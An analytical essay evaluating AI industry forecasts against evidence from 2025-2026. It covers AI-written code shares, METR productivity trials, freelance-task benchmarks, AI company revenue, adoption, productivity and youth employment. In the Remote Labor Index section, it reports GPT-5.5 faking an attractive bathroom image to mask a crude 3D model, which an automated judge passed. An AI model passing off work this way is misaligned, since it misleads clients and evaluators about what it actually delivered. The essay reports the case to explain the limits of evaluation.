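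It can also mislead. Anthropic's engineers were among the heaviest users of coding agents, so Amodei may have mistaken what was about to happen in his own company for what was about to happen everywhere. His view of the long trend may also have been too imprecise for such short deadlines. In 2026 he told Patel that AI had improved about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", and that he might not have predicted the direction of code. That margin is small for a forecast made in 2019, but it is several times longer than the three to six months he allowed in March 2025.

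Comparing these forecasts with those of people who had less to sell is more informative than guessing at motives. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to do tasks lasting months by 2027 to 2029. Kwa and colleagues at METR extended their trend the same year and projected that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Amodei's dates were about a year or two earlier, and his claim went beyond succeeding at half of software tasks. Incentives may explain that difference, but most of his forecast follows from a trend that anyone could have extended.

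## What coding agents did in 2025 and 2026

Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest. Whether that happened depends on whose code is counted. By late 2026, several studies had measured how much more software programmers finish when they use agents, which is a better guide to economic value than the share of code AI writes.

### Amodei's 90%

Shortly before Amodei's forecast, at the end of 2024, American developers were writing about a third of their new functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) with AI support, according to a study in *Science* described in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. The study covered more than 30 million contributions in the programming language Python, made by roughly 160,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Fortune gave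 the figure as 29% in January 2026 and called it the current share, but the data were a year old by then. For Amodei's forecast to hold for all code, AI had to triple its share in nine months.

Large companies gave similar figures in 2025. *The new CEO flex* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in the spring that AI was writing 20% to 30% of the company's code. Marc Benioff of Salesforce said AI did up to 50% of the work in areas such as engineering and customer support, but Salesforce's figure for code alone was close to Microsoft's. Both companies sell AI tools, so they had little reason to understate these numbers.

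When the deadline passed, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the company's forecast. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached customers. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the companies' figures. One start-up founder thought it plausible that AI generated 90% of the code for the parts of a website or app that users see.

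In October 2025, Amodei told Benioff that the forecast was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably took the forecast to be about Anthropic alone, and still concluded that it probably wasn't true yet. Part of the problem is that Amodei's 90% described most of Anthropic's teams, not the whole company. If those teams produced 70% of the company's code, and AI wrote half of the other teams' code, the share for the whole company would be 78%.

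The share rose quickly after that. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code, said that Claude wrote every line he shipped in December 2025.

Some figures in the table count commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project's shared code).

| Whose code | AI's share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New Python functions by American developers on GitHub | About 30% | End of 2024 |
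| Microsoft | 20% to 30% | Spring 2025 |
| Most teams at Anthropic, according to Amodei | About 90% | October 2025 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, according to some of their staff | Close to 100% | January 2026 |
| All commits on GitHub, counting only Claude Code | About 4% | February 2026 |
| Pull requests at one software company that pushed AI hard | About 90% | April 2026 |

Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code was clearly wrong for code in general in September 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger marks it "missed". It was probably a few months early for code at Anthropic. He also suggested that AI might write essentially all code by March 2026, which was roughly right at two AI companies, if their staff are right, and wrong at most others. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) suggests reading "six months" from the head of an AI company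 as six to 18 months. That rule fits the companies that adopted agents fastest, though Todd devised it after seeing the results.

AI's share of new code varies by company, and a high share doesn't necessarily mean that AI has replaced programmers' work. The technology blog Daring Fireball had saved Amodei's forecast, expecting to laugh at it a year later. In March 2026, the blog's *Claim Chowder* conceded that AI might well be writing 90% or more of new lines, but mainly because so much more code was being produced. If programmers still write 100 lines by hand and agents add 900 that nobody would otherwise have written, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing anyone's work.

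Amodei's later account is partly consistent with this. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* quotes him as saying that a company whose code is 90% AI-written usually needs "just as many software engineers", because they edit the code, write the hardest tenth or supervise the agents. But he also said that Anthropic's teams had become roughly ten times more productive. That is a much bigger claim than the 90%, and none of the studies below found a gain close to it.

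### METR's randomised trials

The closest thing to a fair test of productivity is a pair of randomised trials by METR (2026). In the original trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which AI was allowed. Those tasks took 19% longer than the others, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

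These developers were close to a worst case for AI because they knew their projects so well. METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors suggests that an agent can save much less time for someone who already knows the code. The trial also tested the tools of early 2025, so it is poor evidence about any later date.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no effect, but the change from the first trial among the returning developers is large.

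METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because some developers refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. If AI halves the time for 30% of a developer's tasks and doesn't affect the others, the true saving is 15%, assuming all the tasks are equally long. But if the developer holds back that 30%, the measured saving is zero. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Task times had also become harder to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

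In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would help a lot, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. So developers could partly predict where AI would help, which supports METR's suspicion that the missing tasks matter.

In a survey METR published in May 2026 (METR, 2026), the median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's original trial was finding a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so the results don't strictly conflict, but the trial is a good reason to discount the survey. METR's own staff, who knew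 about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Altman's forecast of agents "doing work, coding in particular" in 2025 easily passes the capability test proposed earlier, a two-hour time horizon, because Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours by that November. It doesn't pass the productivity test, which required randomised trials to show at least 10% more usable work per hour. The late-2025 results amount to 4% more for new recruits and 22% more for returning developers, and neither increase is clearly different from zero.

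AI Forecast Ledger marks Altman's January 2025 forecast that agents might "join the workforce" as missed. That seems harsh for such a hedged claim, since by December an agent was writing all the code that one Anthropic engineer shipped.

### A company that ordered a doubling

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company that tried to reorganise around agents. Randomised trials of single tasks can't show the effects of such a company-wide change. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company set no limit on spending on AI tools. The study uses company records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

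The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times the old level. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, so the comparison can't show whether AI caused it. AI therefore probably multiplied output at this company by between 1.5 and 2.09.

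Even the 1.5 figure is uncertain, because developers decided for themselves when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Heavy users tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but more productive people may use AI more. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at 14% to 18%, and one estimate was not statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

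Developers seem not to have split single changes into several small ones, which is the obvious way to cheat on a public target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes both increased faster than pull requests overall. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't show whether the extra features were worth having.

The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. That fits METR's original trial, in which experienced developers worked on mature projects. Differences in project age may explain much of the apparent conflict between studies of coding agents.

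AI users showed no clear extra gain over non-users after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, although both models had sharply raised the time horizon. The comparison is imprecise because few developers were still working without AI by then (36 after Opus 4.6). It would also miss any improvement that reached the whole company at once, such as better automatic reviewers.

#### Who reads the code

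Before a company accepts a pull request, another engineer normally checks it for mistakes. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, and it coped mostly by having AI do the reviews. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The share with comments from human reviewers fell from 39% to 21%.

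Because the total had tripled, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 21/39). But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of the new one.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did the rate of quick follow-up fixes. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weaker evidence against slow damage, because someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change, and fewer people were reading the code. The reversal rate also doesn't measure how much code works but is hard for the next person to change.

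The tools cost very little compared with an engineer's salary. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. But it had been $42 per developer nine months earlier, and the newer figure excludes the cost of reviewing.

### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI beyond merged pull requests to later stages of turning code into a product. They combined GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers with records of when those developers began using AI tools. They then matched each new AI user with a similar developer active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how the output of the two changed.

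A study of three generations of coding tools found that autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone until a task is done brought it to 180%. Releases, the versions developers publish for others to use, increased by only 30%.

The table shows the combined effect of all three generations. The last column, calculated from the multiples, gives the part of the new total above the old level.

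| Measure of output | Multiple of the level before AI | Part of the new total above the old level |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 94% |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 74% |
| Commits | 2.8 | 64% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 60% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 33% |
| Releases | 1.3 | 23% |

These figures help explain how Amodei could be nearly right about lines of code without programming changing to the same degree. If a developer adopted all the tools and still typed as much code by hand as before, AI would write 94% of their code, but they would publish only 1.3 times as many releases.

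#### Why the gain shrinks

Writing code is only part of making software. Suppose a feature takes ten hours: four to write it, three to review and test it, and three to decide what it should do. If an agent cuts the writing to half an hour, the feature takes 6.5 hours and the team can finish 1.54 times as many. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get through human review than others of the same size. If review and testing slow by that much here, to 3.6 hours, the team can finish only 1.41 times as many features. Even if writing took no time, the team could finish at most 1.67 times as many unless it also sped up the other work.

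Agents can speed up some testing by writing and running tests. But an agent that misinterprets what customers want may build the same mistake into both the code and the tests, so the tests pass and someone still has to try the product to find the problem.

Choosing what to build is probably harder to speed up. Faster coding lets a company test more ideas but doesn't make the ideas better. Kwa similarly argues that a large rise in Anthropic's code output doesn't necessarily bring an equal rise in AI research progress, because work other than coding limits the gain. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

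Demirer and colleagues measured how tight this limit is with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The estimate for AI's output and the human work that follows it was 0.25, which is very low. If the two start at 1 and matter equally, the output of the next stage is

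Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code arriving and H is the human effort spent on it. The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, because 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Doubling X while H stays the same raises Y by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but under any weights the gain from extra code has a ceiling as long as people do the next step at the same speed.

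That ceiling rises if agents take over reviewing or testing, which had already begun at the company that ordered a doubling. Developers also kept gaining as they used the tools more, so a study that follows people soon after adoption may miss part of the effect.

#### Do people use the extra software?

Demirer and colleagues also tracked new applications on four marketplaces. From mid-2025, the number of new apps rose sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, rose less on Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge, a site for open-source programs. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and more new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data are not yet enough to tell which.

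Releases and downloads are also imperfect measures of value. A company can update its website every day without recording a release on GitHub, and the study leaves out software that businesses write for their own use, where a tool with ten users might save a lot of money. The 30% could therefore understate what agents contribute, but unless the understatement is very large, the gain is still far smaller than the increase in code.

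### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set a target of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. Much of an AI researcher's day is programming, and the intern is in practice a coding agent. OpenAI itself judged that it had met the target.

The best evidence on the target is OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Besides the rise from 23% to 46% in unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks, the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% between March and October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models for users.

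OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. That could raise the overall rate substantially even if the agents didn't improve. The rate would be 52% if tasks were split evenly between monitoring and serving code, but 68% if researchers learned to make the mix 80% monitoring. The company would still benefit from researchers learning what to delegate.

Whether these figures meet the target depends on what an intern has to do. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction and includes some tasks that take a few days, but it doesn't specify a success rate. The reported time bands stop at eight hours, so success on multi-day tasks has to be extrapolated. If the odds of success keep falling as they do between the two reported bands, agents would complete about 18% of three-day tasks (24 working hours) without help.

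That would be a poor result for an employee working alone, but interns don't work alone, and the definition allows human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. OpenAI probably met its target on a lenient reading. If the target means that the intern usually finishes a multi-day task once someone has explained it, OpenAI probably missed it, judging by the published numbers.

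OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. By October, each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months. If six people with agents get as much done as ten without them, agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive, which is within the range METR's survey found.

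The same researchers complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment. In interviews, they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic similarly reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In a more independent outside assessment, METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the near-doubling in the pace of progress (1.9 times, interval 1.5 to 2.8). But METR had no comparable laboratory working without AI, so it could not rule out that more computing power or better ideas from people accounted for much of the increase.

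## Revenue, adoption, productivity and jobs by late 2026

AI agents had the best chance of succeeding at programming. But Altman's forecast that in 2025 agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" covered companies of every kind, so it also has to be tested on other work.

### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on projects that professionals have already completed, mostly for clients on the freelance site Upwork. The researchers bought samples of past work from 358 experienced freelancers and kept 240 projects. Each has a client's brief, the files needed to do the job and the freelancer's finished work. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, sound editing and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

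Three people compare each agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). These were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total. About 46% of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Some videos ran eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Agents did better at making sound effects, designing logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

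The scores then rose quickly. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Scale Labs, which runs the index with the Center, now has Claude Opus 5.5 first on its leaderboard at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra second at 20.83%. The index has 240 projects, so the two models are one project apart, and each score has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

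Some of the rise came from a better test setup. In July the Center gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work before submission. The spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, up from $30 in the original test. But Claude Opus 4.8 had most of the same advantages and scored only 8.3%, so much of Fable 5's lead probably came from the model itself.

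Even an agent that succeeds may not save money. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each success would have cost about $950 (150/0.158), more than the $633 freelancers charged on average. The true cost was lower, because most attempts stayed under the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the one project in six that was good enough.

Letting AI do that checking is risky. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older AI models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. Catching this required opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI judges are bad at.

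The index also shows why METR's time horizon can't forecast progress in every kind of work. Agents were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. They still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes.

A score of 21% doesn't mean that agents can do 21% of remote work. The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. Including them would probably lower the score. The index also has much less programming and writing than most other tests of agents, which makes its scores lower than theirs. On multi-hour tasks in investment banking, law and consulting, the best agent scores 75.5%, according to *APEX Benchmarks*, a page from Mercor, which makes the test. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on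 both tests rise, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI could do a whole job.

Epoch AI tried a more realistic test, using tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 65% of the available marks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model that earns two thirds of the marks can be worth much less than two thirds of an employee, because someone still has to find what is missing from its work.

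### Did agents join the workforce?

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, argued a year after Altman's essay that the forecast had failed. No company had released an equivalent of Claude Code for other kinds of work, although it had seemed natural that the impressive skill of coding agents would carry over. OpenAI's head of product had promised that ChatGPT would do tasks like filling in paperwork and booking hotels, but Newport describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu. He concluded that nobody knew how to build the digital employees that were supposed to start arriving in 2025.

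Newport holds Altman to a demanding standard. He takes "join the workforce" to mean that a manager could assign projects to an agent as if to an employee, whereas Altman wrote only that the first agents "may" join the workforce. But the first Remote Labor Index results support Newport's main point. In late 2025, a client who gave an agent a whole project would nearly always have got back unusable work.

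The best reply is that the forecast was only a little early. Todd thinks this is true of AI company leaders' forecasts in general, and that most other forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. Within about a year of the first test, the best agents went from completing one freelance project in 40 to more than one in five. This is a strong reply to Gary Marcus, an industry critic who told Newport that language models would never deliver on these promises, but a weaker one to Newport, whose claim was about 2025. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

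Outside software, agents did not meet the forecasts for 2025. By late 2026 they could do some whole projects without help, but they were still far from being able to do a typical office job.

### Revenue and losses

The companies selling AI have nevertheless grown very fast. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI's quarterly revenue was reportedly $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Their combined revenue of $27 billion is $108 billion annualised, or roughly 0.1% of world output.

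| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of about $2.6 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted costs per dollar of revenue | $0.85 | $2.09 |

Adjusted results exclude some costs, such as paying staff in shares, and the two companies may exclude different ones. With all costs included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It mainly blamed computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. The loss also included $2 billion for matching employees' charitable donations. Without that expense, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

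AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Of that loss, $94 billion was an accounting charge related to financing agreements. Some of Anthropic's investors hold notes that convert into shares, and when the notes rise in value, the company has to record a loss even though it pays out no cash. This part of the loss grew because investors thought Anthropic was worth more.

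The spending commitments are a more serious risk. Anthropic has promised to spend $895 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, mostly on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. The company can afford that if revenue keeps growing, but growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

#### The missing $20 billion

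OpenAI had indicated annualised revenue of $70 billion for September 2026, but in October it told investors that the figure was almost $50 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher figure counted the full value of sales made through partners.

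Anthropic and OpenAI record some sales through cloud companies differently, which affects their reported revenue but not their profit. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company that keeps $30, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $30 expense, because it considers itself the seller. For some such sales, OpenAI records only the $70 it keeps. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, who says the choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product.

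The combined $108 billion therefore mixes two methods. If Anthropic's method raised OpenAI's third-quarter revenue in the same proportion as its September figure (70/50), that revenue would be $14 billion, and the combined total would be $124 billion annualised. By OpenAI's method, the combined total would be below $108 billion, by an amount that depends on how much Anthropic's partners keep.

Annualised figures also depend on which period a company multiplies. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters columnist's account of Anthropic's method, which multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use by 13, then adds 12 times monthly subscription income. If a company's sales grow 47% a quarter, multiplying the latest month's sales by 12 gives a figure about 13% higher than multiplying the quarter's sales by four. The same method would exaggerate a slowdown if customers ran fewer agents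 during a holiday month. Fortune (2026) reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, although the company says it is "rapidly growing".

#### Revenue and value

Adding up AI companies' sales can count the same money twice. If a start-up earns $100 from a coding tool and pays Anthropic $60 for the model inside it, the two companies report $160 of revenue, but customers have bought only $100 of software. Statisticians avoid this by counting value added, which is a company's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Anthropic's value added is much smaller than its revenue because it spends so much on computing.

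Revenue can also exclude most of the benefit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was giving American consumers $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. That is more than the two companies' combined worldwide revenue, even though it covers only one country. But the estimate is much less certain than a sales figure, because researchers usually value free services by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give them up.

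Price cuts widen the gap. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Customers paid less for the same service, so Anthropic earned less from it even though the service's economic value didn't fall.

### Who uses AI at work

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it every day, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

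The Census and Gallup figures differ partly because the Census surveys firms and Gallup surveys workers. Most firms are small, but a large share of employees work for big ones. If 20% of 90 five-person firms and 80% of ten 500-person firms used AI, only 26% of all the firms would use it, but those firms would employ 75% of the workers. Some employees also use chatbots that their employer hasn't bought or doesn't know about.

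Both surveys count any use of AI, so only the daily-use figure comes close to testing Altman's forecast. Even that figure combines people who give work to agents with people who ask a chatbot questions.

McKinsey's survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), is closer to measuring value. It found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Meanwhile, S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026) found that businesses were increasing their use of AI, and their planned investment in it, in every region and sector it tracked.

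The benefits could have grown even though the share stayed at 37%, because a company whose gain rose from 0.1% of profit to 5% would count as "any effect" both times. Managers are also guessing at how much of their profit is due to AI. Still, if agents were changing the output of many more companies than a year earlier, the share should have gone up.

### Productivity and the J-curve

American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% in 2025, judging by the baseline in Karger and colleagues' survey of economists. That rate is respectable but well within the range of the decades before ChatGPT.

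By a rough calculation, AI could explain about a quarter of the growth in 2025. Todd reports that people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of that year. If AI cut the labour on those tasks by 27%, the average in the experiments that Acemoglu used, it would save about 1.5% of all labour (0.057 × 0.27). Spread over the three years from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025, that is 0.5 percentage points a year.

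This is probably too high for the economy as a whole. People tend to use AI where it helps, which supports the 27%, but they may not use all the time they save to produce more. If workers turned a third of that time into extra output, AI's contribution would be less than 0.2 percentage points a year. Quarterly productivity figures often swing by several points, so an effect of either size would be hard to see in them.

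Many economists expect the benefits to arrive late. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that a major new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. To benefit from it, firms have to retrain staff, redesign procedures and reorganise their data. National accounts mostly don't record this work as the investment it is, so for a while it appears to produce nothing.

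Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. One year, five of them stop their usual work to redesign the firm's procedures around AI agents. Output falls from $10 million to $9.5 million, and measured productivity falls by 5%. The next year the five return to their usual work, and the new procedures raise output to $10.8 million. Measured productivity rises by 13.7% that year, although the real improvement on the original level is 8%. On a chart, the dip followed by the rise looks like the letter J.

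Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official statistics showed, after counting the hidden investment that went with computers, software and research.

The J-curve fits the facts of 2026 well, with AI companies' revenue rising quickly while their customers' profits and national productivity hardly change. But the early years would look the same if firms had wasted their money on AI. The theory can be tested only once firms that reorganised early have had time to benefit. Research on an older generation of AI offers some support for it. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025) found that American manufacturers that adopted AI tended to become less productive at first, and that early adopters later grew faster. If agents follow the same course, McKinsey's 37% should start to rise within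 a few years.

### Jobs

The clearest signs of change are in hiring, especially of young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In 2025, they had put the gap at 13%, using payroll records and allowing for changes that affected a whole firm at once.

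The 19% gap measures young people's employment in exposed jobs relative to other jobs, not the share of their jobs that AI has eliminated. If employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 90 while employment in other jobs rose from 100 to 111, the gap would be 19%, but the total number of jobs would have risen slightly. Comparing workers within the same firm rules out some explanations, such as a firm cutting all its staff after a bad year, but not causes that affect particular occupations. For example, software companies hired unusually many young programmers in 2021 and 2022, and some of the later fall might have happened without AI.

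French evidence is similar. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. A change can appear in hiring data before it is noticeable in headcount. If a firm of 100 people normally replaces the ten who leave each year but hires only eight this year, its hiring falls by 20% and its headcount by only 2%. If fewer people leave as well, headcount may not fall at all.

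Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, caused much of the decline. This is a useful check on the other two studies, because someone looking only at exposed jobs could have blamed AI for the whole decline. All three findings could still be correct, since AI may have affected the three countries differently, and a general decline could hide a small effect.

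All three studies depend on ratings of which jobs AI can affect. If those ratings are poor, some affected jobs end up in the comparison group, and the estimated effect will usually be too small.

Layoff announcements are weaker evidence. Companies attributed more than 100,000 American job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, as cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the cuts attributed to AI were about 1% of the half-year's total. Some companies may prefer to blame AI rather than poor sales. Others may stop hiring, which layoff counts would miss.

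Freelancers might feel the effects sooner than employees, because a client can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Clients also seem to have cared less about expertise and more about price, since freelancers' education, job history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rate became a better one.

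There is some new demand too. In November, *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, but it is compatible with the other study because clients can spend less on routine translation, for example, and more on setting up AI systems.

The best published score on the Remote Labor Index was only about 4% when Siddiq and Zhang's data ended, so agents completing whole projects can't explain much of the 7% fall. Clients were more likely using chatbots to do small jobs themselves. AI can therefore reduce demand for people's work well before it can replace a freelancer. This makes tests of complete automation a poor guide to when AI will affect jobs.

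## Mathematical and theoretical discoveries in 2026

While agents were still failing most ordinary freelance projects, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Very few forecasters expected this so soon, even among those who thought AI was improving quickly.

### What forecasters expected

Many forecasts refer to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one by the start of 2026. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of roughly that standing was about 2054. In 2025 the experts on the LEAP panel gave AI about a 20% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2030. Todd gave 7% by December 2027.

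The questions differ, but the forecasts are closer than they look. A median of 2054 means a 50% chance within about 29 years. If the chance is the same every year, the probability of success within t years is

P(t) = 1 − 0.5^(t/29)

which comes to 7% by the end of 2027 and 13% by the end of 2030. (Most researchers presumably thought later years likelier than earlier ones, so their own figures would have been lower.) LEAP's 20% is higher partly because its question also counted substantial help.

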